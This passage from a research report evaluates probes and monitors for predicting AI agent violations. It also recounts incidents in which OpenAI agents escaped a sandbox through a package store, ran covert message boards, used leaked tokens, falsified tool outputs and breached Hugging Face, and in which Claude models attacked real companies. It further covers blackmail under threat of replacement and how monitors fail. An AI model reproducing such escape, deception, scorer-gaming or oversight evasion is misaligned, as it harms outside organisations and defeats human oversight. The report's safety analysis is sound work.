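The second test used a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 500 questions about medicine, law and security, each paired with a subtly harmful answer. One answer recommended a dangerous water fast to someone who wanted to lose weight. The researchers prefilled 15% to 55% of the answer and recorded whether the model continued the harmful advice or corrected itself. The probe had to use the activations at the last prefilled token to predict which the model would do. In this report's terms, it had to distinguish violations from abandoned attempts.

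The model corrected itself in about 76% of cases, so always predicting self-correction would be about 76% accurate. The best probe was 5.1 percentage points more accurate, with an AUC of 0.801. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, a write-up of the same study, adds that the signal passed a check in which the researchers shuffled the labels.

Activations from the same point also predicted the question's topic, with an AUC of 0.999. The topic alone may therefore predict much of the behaviour, as the kind of task did in SafetyDrift's data. If the three topics were equally common and the model continued 10% of the harmful medical and legal answers but 52% of the security ones, it would still correct itself 76% of the time overall. A predictor using only the topic would then have an AUC of about 0.76.

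The researchers therefore trained the probe on one topic and tested it on another. It brought no gain in five of the six possible pairings. Zenity Labs concludes that detection before the act is possible only on data similar to the training data, so each agent needs its own detector. Zenity sells security for AI agents and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the failed transfers support it.

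### Emotion vectors

The third test followed up work at Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting emotion vector is a direction that represents a concept such as "desperate", and it does not imply that the model feels anything.

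Researchers can take readings along such a vector, or steer the model by adding the vector to its activations as it runs. In one scenario, an assistant called Alex learns from a company's emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 tried to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it moderately towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it equally far in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%.

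Fomin and colleagues tried a similar scenario on Gemma 3 27B. Readings for "desperate" and "angry" rose as the transcript became more hostile. The researchers then compared two transcripts that were identical for the first 12,704 tokens, after which only one escalated. Up to that point, the activations were necessarily the same, because activations in these models depend only on the text so far. They therefore could not be used to predict which transcript would escalate.

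No monitor could have passed this test, even one that reads the text. The test does rule out the possibility that the model was already leaning towards blackmail before the hostile message arrived. It doesn't show whether readings taken between that message and the blackmail email could have given some warning.

The researchers also checked whether the effect of steering depended on the emotion. The "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 20%, but a random vector of the same size raised it to about 17%. Vectors for cats, weather, sports and geography raised it too. Much of the effect in Gemma therefore probably came from disturbing the model rather than from the emotion itself.

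That explanation fits the Claude results less well. Reversing the direction of a mere disturbance is unlikely to reverse its effect, and steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Vectors for unrelated subjects such as geography would be a stricter control than vectors for other emotions, but the evidence that the "desperate" vector influences Claude's behaviour is fairly strong.

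Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each and found higher "desperate" readings on the versions that led to more blackmail. This is weaker evidence that the readings can give an early warning. The reading before the response was the same for all 50 runs of a version, so it could only distinguish between the six prompts, not between runs of the same one. The researchers also averaged readings over each response, but that average includes the text in which the model plans and writes the blackmail.

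The readings also responded to other people's emotions. One of the sharpest rises came when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague, "I'm begging you to keep this private."

### What an early warning has to pass

These failures suggest four tests for a probe that is supposed to predict an act:

1. It works on unseen scenarios. Researchers should withhold whole tasks or subjects from training, not just individual runs.
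2. It separates runs that share a situation and differ only in what the agent did later. The electricity supplier would take only runs that contain the contractor's request and check whether those that ended in a leak had higher scores.
3. It does better than unrelated directions. If readings along a geography direction predict leaks as well as readings along a "deception" direction, the label "deception" is misleading. The same control applies to steering.
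4. It improves on a monitor that reads the trace up to the same step.

In the second test, as with Karne's repeated requests, a reading taken before the agent starts to write can't distinguish runs that begin identically and diverge through random word choices. If the agent leaks the list in three out of ten such runs, the best possible reading is a 30% chance of a leak for all ten. The supplier can test such a reading by resampling from many points and checking whether higher readings go with higher leak rates.

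Once the agent writes its reasoning, the random choices become part of the text and affect the activations. This may be why *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found that future behaviour was easier to predict from how a probe's score changed during the reasoning than from a single reading.

The fourth test is demanding for a mathematical reason, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out. Let *Y* be whether the agent will commit a violation, *O* everything the model has in front of it, and *A* its activations. For a fixed model, *A* is calculated from *O*, so

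*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0.

This means that the activations add no information about *Y* for someone who already has *O*, so a perfect reader of the text could do at least as well as any probe. In practice, text monitors miss things, and a probe may find some of them with little computation. A probe can also have an advantage when the overseer sees only part of the text, for instance because the developer hides the chain of thought.

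### Runs that contain the same attack

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, applied the second and fourth tests to agents that encounter hidden malicious instructions. Qwen2.5 7B attempted office tasks from AgentDojo in 240 runs with planted instructions and 40 without. It proposed an unsafe tool call in 141 of the 240 attacked runs.

Probes are often trained by comparing unsafe runs with all the others. Most of the unsafe runs in such a comparison contain an attack, which makes them obviously different from the clean runs. Sinha's probe detected whether an attack was present with an AUC of 1.000, even when the agent ignored the attack, but its AUC was only 0.672 when predicting which attacked runs would become unsafe.

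Sinha then trained probes on attacked runs alone, using readings from the two steps before the tool call:

| Monitor | Training runs | AUC | AUC on unseen user tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | Attacked and clean | 0.672 | – |
| Simple probe | Attacked only | 0.763 | 0.747 |
| Logistic probe | Attacked only | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Text classifier | Attacked only | 0.855 | 0.780 |

The simple probe compares each run with the average activations of the two groups, while the logistic probe learns a weight for each activation value. Changing the training runs accounts for about half of the improvement from 0.672 to 0.853, and switching to the logistic probe accounts for the rest. Logistic probes trained on attacked runs also reached 0.896 on a Mistral model and 0.912 on an OLMo model.

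Activations can therefore help predict an act, at least across similar tasks. But the text classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, did about as well. The probe's small lead on unseen tasks is well within the uncertainty. When Sinha asked the same Qwen model to estimate how likely it was to comply, its answers did not reliably predict the unsafe calls.

Sinha suggests that training on the wrong comparison could explain negative results like those of Fomin and colleagues. This explanation fits the Qwen direction, which came from comparing two models, but it fits the Llama test less well, because that probe learned from continued and corrected answers and still transferred poorly.

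### Tool-need and tool-risk probes

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built two probes that run before an agent acts. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, so a reviewer can see which features contributed to an alert.

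On new steps from the dataset used for training, the tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The tool-risk probe was right 90.3% and 88.5% of the time, but most calls were low-risk, so labeling every call "low" would have been right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time. Accuracy understates the risk probe's value, since for GPT-OSS it identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls and wrongly marked 20 of the other 918 as high-risk. Probes on the unprocessed activations were more accurate, at 94.0% and 96.3%, but harder to inspect.

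The risk labels came from keywords in the tools' names, so sending any email counted as high-risk, whatever it contained. A high score therefore predicts the use of a powerful tool rather than a rule violation. A guard could identify the same tools without error by checking the tool's name once the agent proposes the call.

There is clearer evidence that the tool-need probe tracks the situation rather than the model's next action. Its labels came from the dataset's correct next step, which was not always what the model did. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe still detected a need at about 75.5% of those missed steps, close to its 74% detection rate over all steps that required a tool. If it had been predicting the model's action, it should have detected a need less often when the model was about to skip the call.

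The probe's tool-need score could help overseers find unchecked successes. When the supplier's agent is about to change bank details without looking up the identity check, a high score could prompt the agent to stop. But the probe also indicated a need at 23% of the steps that required no tool, and a rule requiring the lookup would be more reliable.

On a benchmark absent from the training data, the tool-need probe matched the correct answer at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The risk labels transferred poorly, with 44% to 53% agreement for both versions of the probe. In one stock-trading example, the probe rated all five steps high-risk, including a routine request for account information, possibly because it was responding to the subject of trading.

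### Stronger results on unfamiliar data

Some probes have transferred much better. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes on a model's middle layers detected kinds of tool-calling error absent from the probes' training data. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, probes predicted three steps in advance whether a household agent based on Qwen2.5 7B would fail its task, with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or above after the researchers removed information about how far the run had progressed, and the signal transferred to new types of task.

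That is a much better forecast than the early ones in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' programming runs. But an agent that fails a household task has not necessarily broken a rule, and a probe can score well by recognising that the agent is already failing. Such a probe might miss the supplier's agent, which could export the customer list competently.

In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect 18 signs of misaligned thinking. On benchmarks outside the training data, covering five kinds of behaviour such as deception and deliberate underperformance, the probes reached an AUC of 0.935, matching a strong language model that judged the same cases. The probes therefore worked on unseen scenarios, but the misaligned thinking they detect may already be under way, so the result is little evidence of how early they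 could warn before an agent acts.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

Even a probe that ranks runs well may not yield a workable threshold. Gao monitored a Qwen agent just after it had read a hidden attack in AgentDojo, with ten attempts at each case. One probe had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 8%, which would still be of little use. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

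Gao also calculates how many harmless cases an overseer needs before choosing a threshold. To be confident at level 1 − *δ* that the false positive rate is at most *α*, the minimum number of independent cases is

*m* = log *δ* / log(1 − *α*).

For a 5% false positive rate at 95% confidence, this gives 59 cases, and for 1% it gives 299. The supplier's earlier target of one false alarm in 105,000 runs would take about 315,000 cases. The cases must resemble the agent's runs in use. Having enough of them does not guarantee the probe will catch anything.

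Results were better on two benchmarks, which covered high-stakes prompts and future refusals. Monitors that combined activations with the text caught 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Probes in use

Developers have had the most success with probes trained specifically to classify situations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) trained probes to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. Its abstract reports a mean AUC above 0.91 on real data that differed from the synthetic training data, which is comparable to the performance of medium-sized language models used as monitors.

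Google has deployed probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the tests that informed this. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with asking a language model to classify the prompt:

| Error | Basic probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
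|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

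The basic probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short attack request barely changes the score when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Agents' traces can also be long, and a probe that averages over a whole run could fail to detect a brief near-miss for the same reason.

The improved probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. The researchers achieved the lowest overall error when they used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide. This is strong evidence that probes can screen prompts cheaply under unfamiliar conditions. The evidence does not cover agents that break a rule while carrying out a harmless request, because the prompt then contains nothing harmful to detect.

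Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has used activation classifiers as the first stage of its monitoring of tool-using models in training and evaluation, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The classifiers run on every token the model generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The whole system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

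The announcement gives no detection rate, false positive rate or lead time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity, and an agent can make many tool calls in that time.

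## The warning signs before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out a week later. It had been running a monitor on some of its agents since late 2025. More than six weeks before the breach, some of its staff had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission.

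### A monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking read each conversation within 30 minutes of it ending, including the chain of thought and tool calls, and sent suspicious cases to people. The monitoring covered more than 99.9% of this traffic and tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

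That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. OpenAI could not confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed, so the agents may have misbehaved more often than the alerts indicate. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently, but those were presumably the easiest to notice.

One alert led OpenAI to reword its own instructions. An agent had received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a command into small steps so that none looked suspicious, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that the instructions had encouraged the blocked attempts. The new wording made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

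The 99.9% was a share of coding traffic, so other kinds of work could go unmonitored without lowering it. OpenAI also monitored many of its large training runs, but not the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those evaluations had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them.

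### Nine weeks of signals

Many agents in OpenAI's research environment had no internet access, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, an internal package store connected to the internet. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how agents used Artifactory to get online and to leave each other messages.

| Date | What agents did | Kind of event | Who noticed at the time | Decision |
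|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to get online through Artifactory and failed | Blocked attempt | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| 26 May | Got online and exchanged messages | Violation of the internet ban | An internal team | No known action to stop it |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | Violation of the limits on the test | On-call security staff | Let the evaluation continue |
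| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory after taking control of it | Violation of the limits on the test | Security staff | Fix the known faults, rebuild, restart |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Violation against an outside company | Nobody at OpenAI | None |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Violation against OpenAI | Security staff | Stop the evaluations |

The attempt on 8 May began with a training exercise that required the agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it had no way to reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The attempt was already a violation under a rule against trying to get online.

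On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Agents that found the note added their own requests, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they did not have to break in. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to get online.

That same day, agents in an unrelated research project found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July breach. But finding the tokens did not give the agents permission to use them, so OpenAI's agents had used an outsider's account without authorization at least 46 days before the breach.

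Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did with this information. The Stack reports that it "took no decisive action".

On 27 June a security tool detected the network scan. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. They may have thought that scanning was normal for agents told to hack, although those instructions covered only a test program, not OpenAI's network.

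Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI discovered this only after the agents' heavy use caused an outage on 4 July. Staff then took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator control and built a replacement. This also erased the message board. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had found it a week earlier.

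OpenAI's log shows three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory. If agents made them, they were a sign that the agents were still looking for a way out. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 35 hours after the failed attempts, agents were online again.

On 10 July an agent found 14 more exposed Hugging Face tokens and shared them on a new message board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

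The alert that finally led to the discovery of the breach came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in the research environment. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

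### What the agents wrote

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

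Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their traces and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so they could fool it, although they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

The agents often admitted this in their reasoning. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

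A few agents refused. One of them wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." A count of violations would omit that agent, but anyone who had read its trace at the time would have learned that the others were hacking. None of the agents tried to tell a person. METR's search found only three to six that considered it, and their reasons for not doing so included having no way to report and reporting not being their task.

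An agent that stops short of an unauthorized action may still take it later. OpenAI describes one that sought to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. If a monitor had logged the pause as an abandoned attempt and closed the case, the entry would soon have been wrong.

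The METR and Redwood investigation has several limits. It covered only seven questions, which the researchers had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the traces were from 7 July or later. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading.

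The traces were not fully reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified the results of some tool calls. For example, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record. The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, so the chain of thought was probably the more trustworthy part of the trace.

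The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the earlier signals, so the public account of who noticed what in May and June, and what they decided, depends on OpenAI's own description.

### Near-misses that training rewarded

After the breach, OpenAI used language models to review the stored reasoning and actions from millions of runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were out of bounds, especially when their tools did not work.

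Training sometimes rewarded this behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that had no setting for the time. The agent discovered that it had full control of the machine and used that to change the time. It received a positive reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat the behavior.

The total rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An overseer who tracked only the total would have missed this increase. As with nuclear precursors, the severity of events mattered more than their number.

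OpenAI published these trends only for a run behind the model that led the attack. They do not show whether probing also increased in models that caused no trouble, so nobody can tell from them how well a rise in probing predicts an attack.

The review also found that agents were most likely to turn to the message board on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 22% of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

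OpenAI could have identified these tasks before the July runs, because it already had the results of earlier attempts. As with SafetyDrift, knowing the task would have given overseers much of the warning without any analysis of the agent's behaviour. But they could not have used it to decide which runs to stop. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 20,000 of them had been spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had solved, more than three times the number that used the board. It would have been more practical to remove the unsolved tasks, or to let agents report impossible tasks without losing reward.

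### Would the newer monitor have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. According to METR, the first agent known to have gained administrator control of Artifactory described the message board in its reasoning on 26 June.

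But the estimate benefits from hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its retrospective monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current monitor includes those improvements, its performance on the same incident is likely to overstate how well it would detect misbehaviour by future agents, which may act differently.

OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. A monitor sensitive enough to catch probing could produce many false alarms in a hacking test, where much of the permitted work looks suspicious. And an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the on-call staff did not do so on 27 June.

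The agents were online three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so even a day's warning might have come after they had left the test environment. The monitor may also work less well on newer models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers and outside experts consider the company's next model, Astra, harder to monitor than its predecessor.

OpenAI's auto-review system, which it already offered in its coding product, is a better test of what was possible at the time. In this system, a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI apparently did not adapt the reviewer to the incident for these experiments, but it chose runs that it knew were dangerous and did not report a false positive rate for this system either.

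### Missing signals and unheeded signals

OpenAI has not reported any alert from the attempt on 8 May or from the breach itself, so better monitoring might have helped in those cases. In late May and on 27 June, staff saw what was happening, but the agents continued. More monitoring would have added little to what staff already knew. They needed a rule about whom to tell and who could stop the run, and OpenAI has since begun to write such rules.

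Early coverage treated the incident mainly as a case of missing signals. On 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff "didn't notice for weeks". OpenAI's publications of 26 August revealed the sightings in May and June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI was inconsistent about how serious this was. Its technical report states that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its statement of the same day says they "should have".

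The unheeded signals gave far more advance warning than OpenAI claims for its new monitor. The late-May sighting came about 46 days before the breach, and the June alert 14 days before.

The importance of these warning signs is easier to see now than it was then. A timeline written after an accident contains only the alerts that turned out to matter, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar alerts its staff handled in the same weeks. If hacking tests triggered a scan alert every day, letting one more run continue would have seemed reasonable. Staff may also have grown used to agents breaking small rules, as NASA grew used to eroded seals, but OpenAI's account gives too little detail to tell. Responders did investigate the June alert and found the message board, so that alert was not lost among false alarms.

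Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the breach by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs, which started after OpenAI erased the old message board, and they built another one. The sighting in late May was a better opportunity, because the model that led the attack was trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI believes this training reinforced its agents' use of improvised channels. Closing both in May might have kept the model from learning to rely on them.

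OpenAI responded quickly to the July outage, but it dealt with the compromised server and not with the agents' behaviour. It repaired the faults that agents had exploited, then gave new agents the same impossible tasks and another shared package store. The people leading the response lacked information that other staff already had. If the team in May and the responders in June had recorded what they saw in a shared log, a search for "Artifactory" on 5 July would have turned up the message board two days before the evaluations restarted.

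## Anthropic's four incidents and what replaying them showed

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching the stored traces of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth.

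In all four incidents, the agents did something they shouldn't have, so none is a near-miss. But the traces contain moments when an agent doubted what it was doing, tried to give up, or stopped. Anthropic restarted the models from some of these moments to find out how easily the runs could have gone differently.

### Seven runs against real systems

The incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden string. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. No prompt specified which systems the agents were allowed to attack. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, and each agent worked alone for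 roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | Hesitation | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside organisation's system and read one person's details | Tried eight times to abandon the task | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and took user records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
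| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's system | Recognised that the company was real | It stopped the attack |

### Hesitations in the traces

Mythos 5 planned to publish its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. At its 81st action it noted that the site's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it dropped this objection because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the site's security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody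 had staged the environment.

The package went online about 1,300 actions later. Anyone who had read the reasoning when Mythos 5 wrote it would probably have had several hours to stop the run. But the agent had been on the real internet since about its 30th action, so the warning came too late if the goal was to prevent access.

Mythos 5's doubt also faded during the run. Anthropic paused the stored run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package. It admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was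 continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

The evidence had not weakened in the meantime. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the agent clearly identified only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet in its reasoning. This suggests that a fresh copy of a model could usefully monitor the original. Its false positive rate would matter, though, because designers of hacking exercises try to make fictional systems look real.

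The internal research model was more careful. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model ended up on the public internet while looking for it. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this was the real internet and decided it was a sealed replica. It then attacked machines with neighbouring addresses, which it took to be targets for other contestants. More than 400 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

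The internal model was the most recent of the three models Anthropic had studied, and the only one that stopped after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic listed the stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism", though it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The early version of Opus 4.6 gave the clearest signal, and nobody had to interpret its reasoning to notice it. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised the task was now impossible, and entered a command to abandon it. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The agent looked for other routes only after that failure, and it reached an outside organisation's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. An alert on the first failed command would have come before the agent left the exercise, and it would have been obvious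 that the right response was to end the run.

The internal model might also have stopped if it had been allowed to end a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic edited the instructions to allow this, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. In replays that started later, when the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

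### How resampling works

A trace contains only one of the ways a run could have continued. Resampling produces others:

1. Researchers pick a point in the stored trace, such as the step just before the agent stopped.
2. They give the model everything up to that point, either unchanged or with an edit, such as a clearer sign that the target is real.
3. The model continues for one turn or several. Nobody wants it to attack the real company again, so in longer replays a second model makes up the results of its tool calls.
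4. Another model, the grader, judges whether the continuation contains the action of interest.
5. The researchers repeat this many times and count.

The share of replays that end in a violation measures how close the agent came to one. It serves the same purpose as the nuclear regulator's conditional probability of core damage, but it is found by counting replays rather than by modeling a plant. Suppose the electricity supplier's agent attaches 4,000 customer records to a draft email and then deletes the draft. If the agent sends the email in 60 of 100 replays from just before the deletion, the supplier was lucky. If it sends the email in only one, the agent was fairly reliable at that point, although a busy supplier might still want to fix the problem.

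A small number of replays can be falsely reassuring. Rearranged, Gao's formula for false alarms gives the 95% upper bound on the true chance of a violation, *q*, after *n* replays without one:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 14% for 20 clean replays, as it was for 20 refusals. The supplier could replay the deleted draft 20 times, see no leak, and still have an agent that would send such a draft about one time in seven. The bound falls to about 6% for 50 clean replays and 1% for 300. It applies only to that point in that run, so more replays of one draft don't show what the agent would do with a different email.

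### Was the internal model's stop luck?

Anthropic replayed the internal model from the point where it had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays and otherwise carried on. Anthropic then tried changing the evidence or adding text to the model's reasoning:

| Change | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details edited to look fake | 0% |
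| Neutral text added to the reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Statement that the situation is real | 100% |

The stop was therefore a response to evidence, since it never happened when the company looked fake. But it was also partly luck, because the same evidence usually didn't produce it. Adding the neutral text, which served as a control, raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. An edit can therefore have some effect regardless of its content, but that effect was much smaller than the jump to 100%.

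An overseer with only 20 replays would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no stops (0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.32). An overseer would need 53 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Despite the low rate, the model might eventually have stopped the attack. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, half of its runs would stop within about 120 actions, and 95% within about 530. But if it settles on an argument early and keeps relying on it, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Ten-action replays are too short to tell, and longer ones would depend more and more on tool results that another model had invented.

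### What moved the other models

Mythos 5 acted much the same whether or not it thought its target was real. Anthropic replayed it from just before it committed to publishing the package and added technical signs that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. So it must have done both in at least a third of the replays with the added signs, and in one of them it wrote "proceeding regardless".

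The agent changed course only when it was told outright, in a tool result, that the host was on the public internet. It then never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated site where it could publish it. Expressed doubt in an agent's reasoning is therefore a reason for an overseer to look at the run, but not to expect the agent to stop.

Reminding Mythos 5 of the limits of its task worked well but wore off quickly. Near the points where it took harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a message telling it to leave alone any system that its task did not name:

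| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

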